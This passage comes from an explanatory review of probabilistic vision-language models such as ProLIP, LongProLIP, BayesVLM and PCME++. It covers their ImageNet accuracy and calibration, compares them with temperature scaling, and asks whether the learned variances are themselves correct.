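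Modelling variance did not reduce accuracy. When trained on equal amounts of data, ProLIP classified 67.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly without further training, and CLIP classified 67.2%. The variances themselves helped only a little. CLIP-type models usually try many phrasings of each class name, and leaving out the most uncertain phrasings raised the accuracy of a ProLIP trained on more data by 0.1 points. Reweighting the phrasings using some example photographs raised it from 74.6% to 75.8%. *LongProLIP* (Chun, 2025) extended the model from 64 text tokens to 256, which somewhat reduced its general classification ability.

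None of this shows whether the confidence is calibrated. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. *Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models* (2024) tests this for BayesVLM, a method that adds uncertainty estimates to an already trained CLIP model. BayesVLM was about as accurate as CLIP, was less overconfident when wrong, and had the smallest calibration error of the methods compared.

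One of those methods was temperature scaling, which corrects overconfidence by dividing all similarities by one well-chosen number. It applies the same correction to a blurred photograph as to a sharp one, yet it did about as well as BayesVLM on a measure that penalises confident mistakes. It therefore seems that one number can correct much of CLIP's overconfidence, and that estimating uncertainty separately for each input adds a smaller improvement.

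The same work also applied its method for computing similarities between Gaussian embeddings to PCME++, an earlier probabilistic image-text model. Accuracy stayed the same and calibration consistently improved, so variances learned in training can make class probabilities more reliable. This doesn't show that the variances themselves are correct. Class probabilities could be well calibrated even if every patch were twice as wide as it should be, as long as the step that turns similarities into probabilities compensated for the error.
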